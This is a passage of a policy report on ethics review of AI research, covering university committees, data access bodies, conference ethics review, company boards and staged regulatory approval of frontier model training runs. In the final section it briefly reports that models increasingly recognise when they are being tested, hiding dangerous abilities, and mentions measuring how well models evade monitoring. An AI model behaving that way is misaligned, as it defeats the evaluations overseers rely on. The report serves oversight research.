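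Other parts of the plan would need less new legislation. Committees could train their members, recruit computer scientists and data protection experts, or call in consultants. They could also use an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured set of questions about an automated system's effects, and involve the people whose data researchers want to use. Ferretti and colleagues also suggest a specialised "data review board" to examine a project's technical features and its effects on individuals and society. The board would take over work that ordinary committees are poorly equipped to do.

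The University of Oxford has taken a more cautious route. Its central research ethics committee began reconsidering its approach to AI in 2023 and held a half-day workshop in March 2024. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report that participants thought the existing principles and committees provided a good basis for reviewing AI. They made seven recommendations:

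- research what makes an AI project high or low risk, and update the criteria regularly
- set up a panel of specialists to advise the committees
- train committee members
- work with researchers and patient groups on clear explanations of AI for participants
- keep a register of studies that develop or use AI
- try a "rolling review" of projects that are likely to change a lot while they are under way
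- evaluate that trial, and ask whether existing amendments and annual reports could do the same job

When the paper appeared in December 2025, Oxford was setting up the advisory panel and the register, and monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. The university was still considering the training. The register could be the most valuable of these changes because it would provide the list of projects that a random audit needs.

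A team may switch to a newer model between approval and the start of the study, and a committee that reviewed the original plan would not know about the change. Rolling review addresses this weakness, but Oxford had not published any results from such reviews, so it is too early to say whether they catch problems or mainly create paperwork.

The workshop did not solve the problem that led Stanford to create its panel. Participants discussed AI's effects on society and its energy use, but could not turn those concerns into a recommendation for the committee. They did not know how to decide, for example, whether a cancer study deserved more electricity than an art project. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the committees that control access to data may be better placed to consider these questions. The participants were mostly researchers and committee members, so people whose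 records train these models had little say in the workshop's conclusions.

### Duplication, delay and private money

Ferretti and colleagues warn that the data review board they propose could overlap with existing committees, duplicate their work and make it unclear who is responsible. The last danger is probably the most serious. Several bodies checked parts of Foresight's arrangements in advance, but none is known to have assessed the model itself. Another committee would not have helped if it had also assumed that someone else was assessing the model.

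Clear boundaries between review bodies reduce duplicated work. Huang tells Emory's researchers that the board should generally not repeat technical checks done by the university's information security staff. A society panel could likewise leave consent and data storage to the ethics board.

The Stanford team also accepts review without a separate panel. The National Science Foundation already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, and the team proposes that it also ask how the work could cause harm. One or two extra reviewers could then join the existing assessment of each proposal. Stanford HAI expects this to take less time than creating a new process. This seems the best way for other funders to begin, especially as nobody has shown that a separate panel works better.

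There is little evidence about delay. Stanford's exchange takes one or two weeks, which matters little for a project that may run for years. At Veterans Affairs, however, the board asked about AI through several rounds of correspondence on a study that used none. Some participants in the Oxford workshop feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high risk. They contrasted a new diagnostic tool, which might deserve a full review, with a project that uses AI to turn research findings into art. Emory's screening and Oxford's planned risk criteria are sensible responses to this concern. Marymount's rule has the opposite effect, although an exemption might take only a few minutes.

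Privately funded projects are harder to cover. Stanford's panel has authority only over researchers who seek money from a participating programme, so a professor with a company grant can avoid it. Marymount can set rules for its own researchers but not for a technology firm. Ferretti and colleagues want the same standards for public and private projects, which would require legislation in most countries.

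A public institution can still question a company that needs something from it. The lung cancer company had to answer the Veterans Affairs board because it wanted to study the department's patients. A hospital or university could set similar conditions before it provides data. But a company that already has its own records and computers would not have to accept those conditions.

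## Checks by data access committees, conferences and companies

Other bodies can stop or change a training project, even one that no ethics committee has seen. The organisation that holds the data can refuse to share it, a conference can refuse to publish the results, and a company can review its own researchers' work.

### Who gets the data

A data access committee decides who may use a database and on what conditions. It may be a formal panel at a national institute or two people in a university laboratory. According to WHO, there is no widely accepted framework for how these committees should work. Unlike ethics committees, they are supposed to promote data sharing as well as limit its risks.

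McKay, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases*, argue that data access committees should take on ethical review of AI projects, mainly because researchers can often use de-identified medical data with little or no ethics review but still have to ask whoever controls it. The access committee therefore sees projects that an ethics committee misses. Its members usually understand the data, and many already make some ethical judgements. McKay and colleagues cite research by Shabani and colleagues in which committees restricted or flagged politically or culturally controversial uses.

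In the United States, these committees have another advantage, because the long-range effects clause doesn't apply to a hospital deciding whether to share its records. If a lab asked for records to build the model that predicts alcohol dependence, the hospital's access committee could refuse because employers might misuse the model.

A committee can also keep some control after it approves a project. It can limit the project to a stated purpose, forbid attempts to re-identify patients and make the team apply again for any new use. If the data stay in a secure environment, as they did for Foresight, the committee can decide whether the trained model may leave. It could first test how much the model has memorized and how well it works for children, and release the project's results without the model if it does poorly. A committee that sends out copies of the data has to rely on a contract,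 and will struggle to find out what the team does on its own computers.

In New Zealand's public health service, the same national AI governance group reviews requests for patient data to develop AI tools and decides whether to endorse tools for use in the health system. The group includes technical, legal, ethical, clinical, patient and Māori perspectives, among others. An internal laboratory can test a tool's accuracy and bias on New Zealand data.

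WHO describes one of the group's cases, from New Zealand. Assisted dying became legal there in 2021 for people with a terminal illness likely to kill them within six months, and some people wondered whether an algorithm could identify patients within that limit. The prediction seemed feasible and potentially accurate, but the group worried about who would see it, how seeing it might affect those caring for the patient, and whether doctors would come to depend on it. A committee that checked only data security would have had no reason to raise these concerns.

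### Objections to relying on the data holder

The most serious objection is that an access committee serves the organisation that holds the data, which may want the fees, publications or prestige that come from sharing it. McKay and colleagues point out that in small research groups, the lead researcher and a junior colleague may handle every request. They could be the applicant's collaborators or rivals. McKay and colleagues suggest that funders set up central committees for such groups, or that applicants show they have already had an independent ethical review. Requiring that review could send a project back to an ethics committee that exempts it from review.

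Expertise is also uneven. Members who know how to protect a database may not know which uses a particular community would fear. McKay and colleagues want committees to include ethicists and members of the public. They distinguish patients, who know what it is like to depend on the service, from other citizens, who may think more about society as a whole. Including these members would probably help, but it can't guarantee that everyone with a stake hears about a project. Foresight's developers said that members of the public had taken part in its approval, yet the doctors responsible for the records did not know about the model.

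Some communities avoid the conflict of interest by controlling the data themselves. Māori principles of data sovereignty call for Māori to control data about them and benefit collectively from its use, and sometimes put the community's rights above an individual's. Members of a data cooperative store their records together and decide as a group who can use them. WHO thinks these approaches may not work on a global scale. They also suit a community that already has a way of making decisions better than a group without one, such as everyone with a history of depression.

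The European Union is building a much larger system, the European Health Data Space, in which national health data access bodies will issue permits for research on patients' records. Most of the rules on secondary use will apply from 2029, and patients will be able to opt out. Critics cited by WHO fear that these bodies will have little power to refuse requests, so that researchers get data "almost by default". Researchers might also seek approval for a doubtful practice from whichever access body, data protection authority or ethics committee is most likely to give it.

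Data access committees review only projects that request data from them. A lab that scrapes public photographs does not apply to anyone, and a company that already holds millions of records can use them without applying. An access committee with the right members and a secure environment can therefore do well on three of the four tests and still never see these projects.

### What conferences ask of researchers

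Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and acceptance by a leading one can help a career. Submissions to one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Other researchers review each paper, usually after its authors have finished training the model.

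In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms to society. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) thought the statements might help researchers anticipate misuse, but could also make ethics an afterthought. They pointed to an earlier experiment in which British nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their proposed work. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

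In 2021, NeurIPS made the impact statement optional and focused it on negative effects, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. It also gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and said that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Judging by its published figures, it has rarely done so.

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers sent or flagged for ethics review | Published outcome |
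|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics advisers | Four rejected; seven accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | One rejected on ethical grounds; eight accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 flagged; the conference's reports differ | Four dataset papers had problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No count of rejections |

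The four rejections in 2020 may not have been purely about ethics, because the conference had said it would not reject papers solely for their impact statements. The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and leave out the separate datasets track, which rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They report one main-track rejection, of a paper whose authors could not have made the necessary changes before the publication deadline.

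NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 11% of dataset papers for ethical concerns that year, compared with 3.2% of papers in the main track. Of the 81 dataset papers flagged in 2022, 31 had confirmed problems (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). Common concerns included consent, privacy and web scraping, which an ethics committee might have raised before anyone collected the data.

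### How a flagged paper is handled

An ordinary reviewer who notices a possible ethical problem flags the paper, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. They can recommend changes, and the authors can reply. The ordinary reviewers and the academics who manage them still decide whether to accept the paper, although the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The conference keeps the flag confidential. If the paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics review.

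This procedure depends on someone flagging a paper, and reviewers do so inconsistently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports an experiment in which the organisers of the 2021 conference had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one, but whether a paper was sent to ethics review still depended largely on who read it.

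The ethics reviewers disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues looked at papers with two ethics reviews where at least one reviewer found no ethical issue. In 42% of these cases, the other reviewer found one. Some ordinary reviewers flagged papers only because they thought the results were poorly presented.

Simple searches of the 2021 submissions caught some problems that reviewers had missed. The organisers found papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, including Duke's campus footage. The Duke board had lost control of that footage years earlier, so the conference could act on its use when the board could not. Under the current rules, authors should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticize them.

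### Why a paper about patients can answer "not applicable"

NeurIPS requires every paper to include the checklist and rejects those without it before review. In one question, authors must say whether they describe the risks to study participants and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or an equivalent body. They can answer "not applicable" if their work involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

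*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) gave that answer correctly, because it is a theoretical argument about emotional harm. A team that trained a model on ten million de-identified hospital records could also give it honestly, because the team recruited no participants and its institution may have classed the project as involving no human subjects. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook requires authors to follow their institution's review process if researchers or a technical system interact directly with people, and training on existing records involves no such interaction.

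The conference therefore has the same gap as the Common Rule, though it had a reason for not requiring every author to get approval. Luccioni and colleagues explain that access to IRBs varies greatly between countries. A strict requirement could exclude a good researcher whose university has no board, and would do little about a project that a rich university's board exempts. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, warns authors that a board's approval may not settle every ethical issue.

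Other rules give NeurIPS reviewers more reasons to question a paper. Authors who create a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. The checklist also has questions about harm to society and safeguards for releasing risky models. A reviewer could therefore question the hospital model even though the authors had correctly skipped the question about human subjects. But authors can decide for themselves that their model poses no high risk of misuse, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection.

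A better question for such papers would be who gave permission to use the data, and whether that permission covers training and releasing the model. This question can be answered without defining a human subject. Foresight's developers would have had to address the dispute over COVID-19 research to answer it.

### Do flags change the research?

A conference can influence authors who want their papers accepted. In 2021, NAACL, a conference on language technology, conditionally accepted seven papers that raised ethical concerns, and six were eventually accepted, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Most of the conditions involved explaining how the authors had handled ethics review or websites' terms of use. These conditions gave readers more information about the research, but explaining how a team scraped a website does not help the people whose posts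 it took.

The best evidence about lasting effects comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers flagged 107 papers for ethics in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They found 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

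The revised versions of 217 papers showed no change related to the ethical concern. In another 153, the authors mainly changed how they discussed the concern. Authors changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17%), for example by removing identifiers or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while the original reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

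Some of the flags were probably mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2022, about a quarter of flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. If the same was true at ICLR, and none of those papers changed, a real change would still have followed only about 23% of justified flags. The study would also miss any project that a team abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to ethics, and the researchers could interview only three authors about their motives.

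Timing explains much of this, since collecting new data after a rejection is much harder than rewriting the introduction. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), which introduced the Stanford panel, criticized conference requirements because they take effect only at the end of a project. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, and that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Disclosure would be easier to introduce, and it would stop authors from escaping a justified concern just because the next reviewers missed it.

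Conferences do fairly well on two of the four tests, since they can consider harm to society and their reviewers understand machine learning. But conferences review only the papers that researchers choose to submit, and by then the model may already be public. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review. Authors whose paper is rejected can still use the model, sell it or submit the paper to another conference.

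### Companies reviewing their own work

A company's reviewers can see a project from the start, whether or not it uses named records or leads to a paper. WHO reports that nearly every large technology company has an ethics committee. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft and DeepMind credited the NeurIPS process with helping to prompt their own reviews, so conferences may have influenced some projects indirectly.

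Facebook tightened its research rules in 2014 after the outcry over its experiment on users' emotions. In 2016 it published one of the more detailed accounts of a company's review process in a law journal. Researchers received training, and a manager who knew the subject read each proposal and could approve it or send it to a standing group of employees from different parts of the company. The group considered the study's value to Facebook, its users and society, and the harm it might do. It also considered whether users would expect such research and whether the team had protected users' information.

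These are sensible questions, and the last two would suit a project that trains a model on users' posts. But the process relied on managers to recognize which proposals needed a closer look, and a manager may also want the research to succeed. The group could consult outsiders, but all its members worked for Facebook. People outside the company could not tell how often the group refused a project.

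Microsoft Research runs an ethics review programme with its own IRB, which has registered with HHS. That makes its process look more like a university's, though registration alone proves little. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office registered a board that did not exist.

Independent members do not solve the problem if the company can ignore them. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Resigning publicly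 seems to have worked after the members' formal advice failed, but they could do it only once.

Internal review also has to produce good evidence before a product reaches patients. WHO describes an AI tool that Epic Systems, a large medical records company, developed and released to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that the tool missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it issued alerts for nearly one in five hospital patients. Epic disputed the findings and later released a new version. Epic's own reviewers could have asked for an outside test before hospitals bought the first version.

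### What independence would require

McKay and colleagues define ethical review as oversight by people who have some ethical expertise and no conflict of interest in the research. Employees reviewing their own company's product can't fully meet that definition, however conscientious they are. A company could come closer to meeting it by changing how it chooses and pays reviewers, and what it lets them see, publish and stop.

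The managers responsible for a product should not choose its reviewers. A group of hospitals or a public body could appoint most of the review committee for fixed terms, so that the company could not remove members for unwelcome decisions. This would be stricter than the rule for American IRBs, which need only one outside member.

Money can influence a board even if its members work elsewhere, because a commercial board that charges for each review needs repeat customers. In the same 2009 investigation, the Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and submitted a fake trial of it to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. One bad decision isn't enough to show that payment was the cause, but a company could reduce the temptation by funding a board several years in advance, regardless of its decisions.

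Reviewers also need to know where the training data came from, see the test results and talk to the engineers, and they should be able to commission their own tests. But staff may be franker with a colleague than with an outside reviewer who could embarrass the company. The best arrangement may be an internal team that follows the project from the start, plus an outside board with the right to see everything that team sees.

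The board should be able to publish its recommendations and say when the company rejects them, leaving out trade secrets and personal data. Companies often ask outside advisers to sign confidentiality agreements, which would have prevented Axon's board members from explaining why they were resigning.

The power to stop work is the hardest for a company to give away, because its directors remain legally responsible for the business. They could let the review board block the release of a model but not the research behind it. A weaker version would let the review board delay a release for 60 days while the directors published their reasons for disagreeing. If either arrangement rested on company policy, the directors could change the policy when it became expensive. A law, or a contract with the hospitals that supply the data, would be harder to escape.

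### What can still get past all three

| Check | Timing | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access committee | Before training, and again before a model leaves a secure environment | The data and the stated purpose, plus any test results it demands | Refuse or end access, set conditions, keep the model inside |
| Conference | After training, and sometimes after release | The paper, the checklist and the authors' replies | Ask for changes or refuse to publish |
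| Company review | Any stage, including after release | Potentially everything | Whatever the company or the law allows |

Data access committees have the best combination of timing and power, and companies could have the best information. If a hospital shared its records through a secure environment, its access committee could require tests for data leaks, a conference could check how the researchers reported those tests, and a company's reviewers could monitor how the product performed. Together, these checks would cover much of what an ethics committee misses.

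The checks can also fail together, because each may rely on another. An access committee may accept an ethics committee's letter saying that a project is exempt. The researchers can then tell a conference that the question about human subjects does not apply, and their company can treat the published paper as reassurance. All of this can happen without anyone considering what the model might do to patients. Each body should record what it examined and pass that record on with the data or the model.

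Better records would not help if a company trains on data it already owns or has scraped, publishes nothing and uses the model internally. Such a company does not need approval from a data access committee or a conference, so only its own reviewers could object to the project.

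## Lessons for approving the training of frontier models

Most companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, pay for the training themselves and own or rent the computers. Outside China, hardly any law requires them to consult an ethics committee first. Some researchers therefore want an outside body to approve each large training run before it starts. They point to institutions that already have similar powers, such as ethics committees and nuclear regulators.

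The argument for requiring approval before training is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Someone may steal it, or the developer's own staff may use it internally. A government that checked only releases would miss both. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a body that approves training has much less evidence than one that approves releases.

### Two proposals

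*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system that a government could introduce in steps. At first, a company would have to tell the government about a planned training run. As models became more dangerous, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already prepare these. The safety case would cover what the developer expects the model to be able to do, and how it will test the model and protect it from theft. Outside assessors could comment. Eventually, a regulator would have to approve the run, and would refuse if the company could not show that the risks were low enough.

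Belfield would also require companies to meet security standards, perhaps based on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should be enough to keep out criminal gangs. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres, and a late reply might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The regulator would decide separately whether the company could release the finished model. A company that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips, so the regulator, unlike American ethics boards, would have leverage over privately funded work.

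Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a binding veto, modelled partly on institutional review boards, to stop armies and police forces from misusing AI research. A committee could block a project that met a condition set in advance, such as a credible plan to use it for surveillance of a marginalized group. People from the communities at risk would have as much say as the technical experts. Researchers could appeal, and rules would protect people from retaliation for objecting to a project. Universities could write the veto into their licences, and funders into their grants.

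The proposed veto covers transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication", so it would not control training. But the paper's own sample grant condition has a committee review some research before publication. To apply the veto to frontier model training, a government would have to move it to the point where a company commits its computers to a run.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of why a veto matters. If n organisations share responsibility and each coordinates with the next with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n. This is about 13% with the paper's default values of six organisations and α = 0.95. They assume that a veto raises the share to 100%, so the model isn't evidence that a real committee would use its veto well. But the Foresight case suggests that the worry about divided responsibility is fair.

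### What carries over from ethics committees

A body that approves the training of frontier models could have an ethics committee's power to refuse a project before it starts, but it would lack comparable evidence. A committee reviewing a drug trial usually has results from animals and often from earlier patients. A body reviewing a training run would have results from older or smaller models, which would only partly help it predict what the new model could do. Training normally begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and researchers summarize its errors in a number called the loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But developers then use reinforcement learning, which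 rewards the model for results such as working code, and the loss doesn't measure what this adds. Before training, the body could check whether the company's computers were secure, but it could only guess how good the finished model would be at hacking.

The power to suspend a project suits training well. Developers can resume a stopped run from the latest saved copy of the model, so a suspension mostly causes delay and expense, whereas stopping a drug trial may deprive patients of a treatment that works. A body overseeing training would need wider grounds for suspension than an American review board has. It should be able to act before anyone has broken a rule or suffered harm, for example when a model suddenly does much better than forecast at designing cyberattacks.

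Outside members are essential but hard to find, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. That may be acceptable for a public report, but a body that had to approve or refuse a training run would need to keep and use all the evidence,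 even if it could not publish it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This resembles the mix of inside and outside reviewers that would make company ethics boards more independent. However, the evaluators would be there by invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw.

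Paying evaluators can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that relies on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still be lenient with a company in the hope of more work, as a commercial ethics board might. A government could avoid this by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

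Continuing review is worth copying, but on a different schedule. A training run may last a few months, so an American board's first yearly review could come after the model was in use. Reviews would have to be timed to events in the training.

Local review is the part of the research ethics system that suits frontier models least. A hospital's board may know its patients and doctors, which helps it judge a consent form. A frontier model could harm people anywhere, and a committee at each company would be reviewing its employer's most valuable product. Local boards also disagree a great deal, as the Veterans Affairs study of 43 sites found, and a developer could exploit this by moving a project to a more lenient board. Only a few companies train frontier models, so one national body could review them all and make better use of the few independent experts.

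The deepest difference is whom the review protects. An ethics committee protects a study's subjects, but a frontier model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers could harm anyone, and nobody can ask the whole public for consent. A board that read the Common Rule's long-range effects clause strictly would have to ignore nearly every reason for reviewing a training run. Sahoo and colleagues recognize this limit, but they are less careful when they write that boards have "demonstrably constrained research harms" since Tuskegee. Research has become safer since then, but laws and professional attitudes also changed, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from the boards.

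The people who make decisions about risks to everyone should also be accountable to the public. A university can appoint its own ethics board because the board mainly protects that university's research subjects. But a legislature needs to authorize any body that decides whether a company may build a model that could endanger strangers.

### Biosafety review as a closer model

Research on dangerous microbes is a better comparison, because an accident could infect people outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had rules for genetic engineering since 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for such work needs a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. Some experiments also need approval from NIH. Laboratories work at one of four containment levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes.

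Matching precautions to danger is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A regulator might not be able to predict exactly what a model will do, but it could still require better security for a run that might produce a powerful hacking tool than for one that probably won't. It also makes sense for the developer's own safety staff to handle routine changes and send the most dangerous projects to a national body.

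The record of biosafety review is mixed, however. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board considered the danger only when the papers were ready for publication. It advised the journals to leave out important details, then dropped that advice a few months later after reviewing revised versions. The viruses already existed, so the board could only debate who should have access to the methods. Conferences face much the same limit when they review the ethics of models that have already been trained.

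In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments of this kind. In 2017 HHS introduced a pre-funding review of projects likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. Funding agencies referred only a handful of projects to it in the following years. This could mean that few projects were dangerous enough, or that the agencies interpreted the rule too narrowly. Either way, a strict review achieves little if someone else decides which projects reach it, as ethics committees have found with de-identified data.

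Models are also harder to contain than microbes in one respect, because other people can change what a model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on 110 harmful human viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. A regulator could have approved the original training data without preventing this. Software that lets a model plan and use tools can also make it more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

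Someone who designs a dangerous DNA sequence on a computer still has to obtain the DNA, and the companies that make it can screen orders. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can help people disguise a sequence, so this screening is far from perfect. But someone who uses a model to break into a computer may need no physical material, so the check on the model itself matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

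### One proposed run

Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over four months. Two-thirds of the operations would go to pretraining and the rest to reinforcement learning, much of it in programming and computer security. The company's current model is already good at finding flaws in software. A national body has to decide whether to review the run, what to ask for and when to look again.

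A common way to choose training runs for review is to count their operations. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. This measure is attractive because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but may learn what the model can do only afterwards. Under this rule, the proposed run would not be reviewed.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the company later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models might still have used more. Even so, a body that relied on this threshold to trigger review would not have reviewed most of the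 Claude models released that year. Belfield had assumed that computing power would keep driving progress, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if more of it came from better algorithms.

Lowering the trigger to 10²⁵ operations would cover the proposed run, but probably also many models that pose little danger. It would also need lowering again before long. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to replace the measure itself, not just the number.

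*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests instead limiting the total computing a company uses to make its models more capable, so that the company could not get around the limit by dividing one large run into several small ones. Because a company could relabel this work as safety research or product development, the paper favors counting too much over counting too little. This approach could control a company's pace, but it would not show which of its models were dangerous.

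The best trigger for requiring a company to report a proposed run is what its existing model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some developers already decide in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A regulator could set these capability thresholds for all developers. Once a company's model reached one, the company would have to report any run likely to produce a better model, however little computing it used. A compute threshold would still cover companies with no earlier model to test.

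The body could then ask for evidence that can exist before training:

- tests of the current model, including versions with extra tools and versions fine-tuned to remove its safeguards
- results from small trial runs, with a forecast of the full model's loss
- a description of the training data and the tasks in the reinforcement learning
- an outside inspection of the company's security
- the test results at which the company promises to pause

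The body could not tell from any of this how good the finished model will be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, and a higher index score means that it is more capable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
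| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored well below o3. A review body that assessed these models only at the end of pretraining would have been badly wrong about which would score highest.

The safety case has a related weakness. The company might argue that the model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards will work, or that it will not be misaligned, meaning that it will not pursue aims its developers never intended. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the other two depend on tests that nobody can run until the model exists. Even available evidence can be hard to interpret. In its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

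The body should therefore approve the run in stages:

1. Before the start, it approves pretraining only, once inspectors are satisfied with the security.
2. After pretraining, it compares the loss with the forecast and tests the model before allowing reinforcement learning.
3. During reinforcement learning, it sees test results after each fifth of the planned computing, or sooner if the model reaches one of the agreed warning levels.
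4. Before staff use the model widely inside the company, it checks how they will monitor the model's actions.
5. Before release, it reviews longer tests, and the company must report later changes that add important abilities.

Some tests are too slow to run during training and belong at the end. In one that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. During training, the body would have to rely on quick automatic tests, which are becoming less dependable. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are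 getting harder to measure.

If the model found twice as many serious software flaws at the third stage as the company had forecast, the body could pause the run while the company improved its security, or let the run finish on condition that only a small team could use the model. An ethics board that had approved the whole project at the start would not face this decision.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a voluntary version of staged approval. Companies would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to relying on loss, because a company could change it by altering how it trains or scores the model. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.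 Anthropic would also measure overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Under United States and European Union law, a company does not need approval to train a frontier model just because the model may be dangerous. China's ethics review rules come closest to requiring such approval. American and European rules mostly cover what companies publish, report or release.

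In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a US government framework for checking models shortly before release. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order tells security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets developers ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered. The government can then get access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, so it provides no basis for controlling training.

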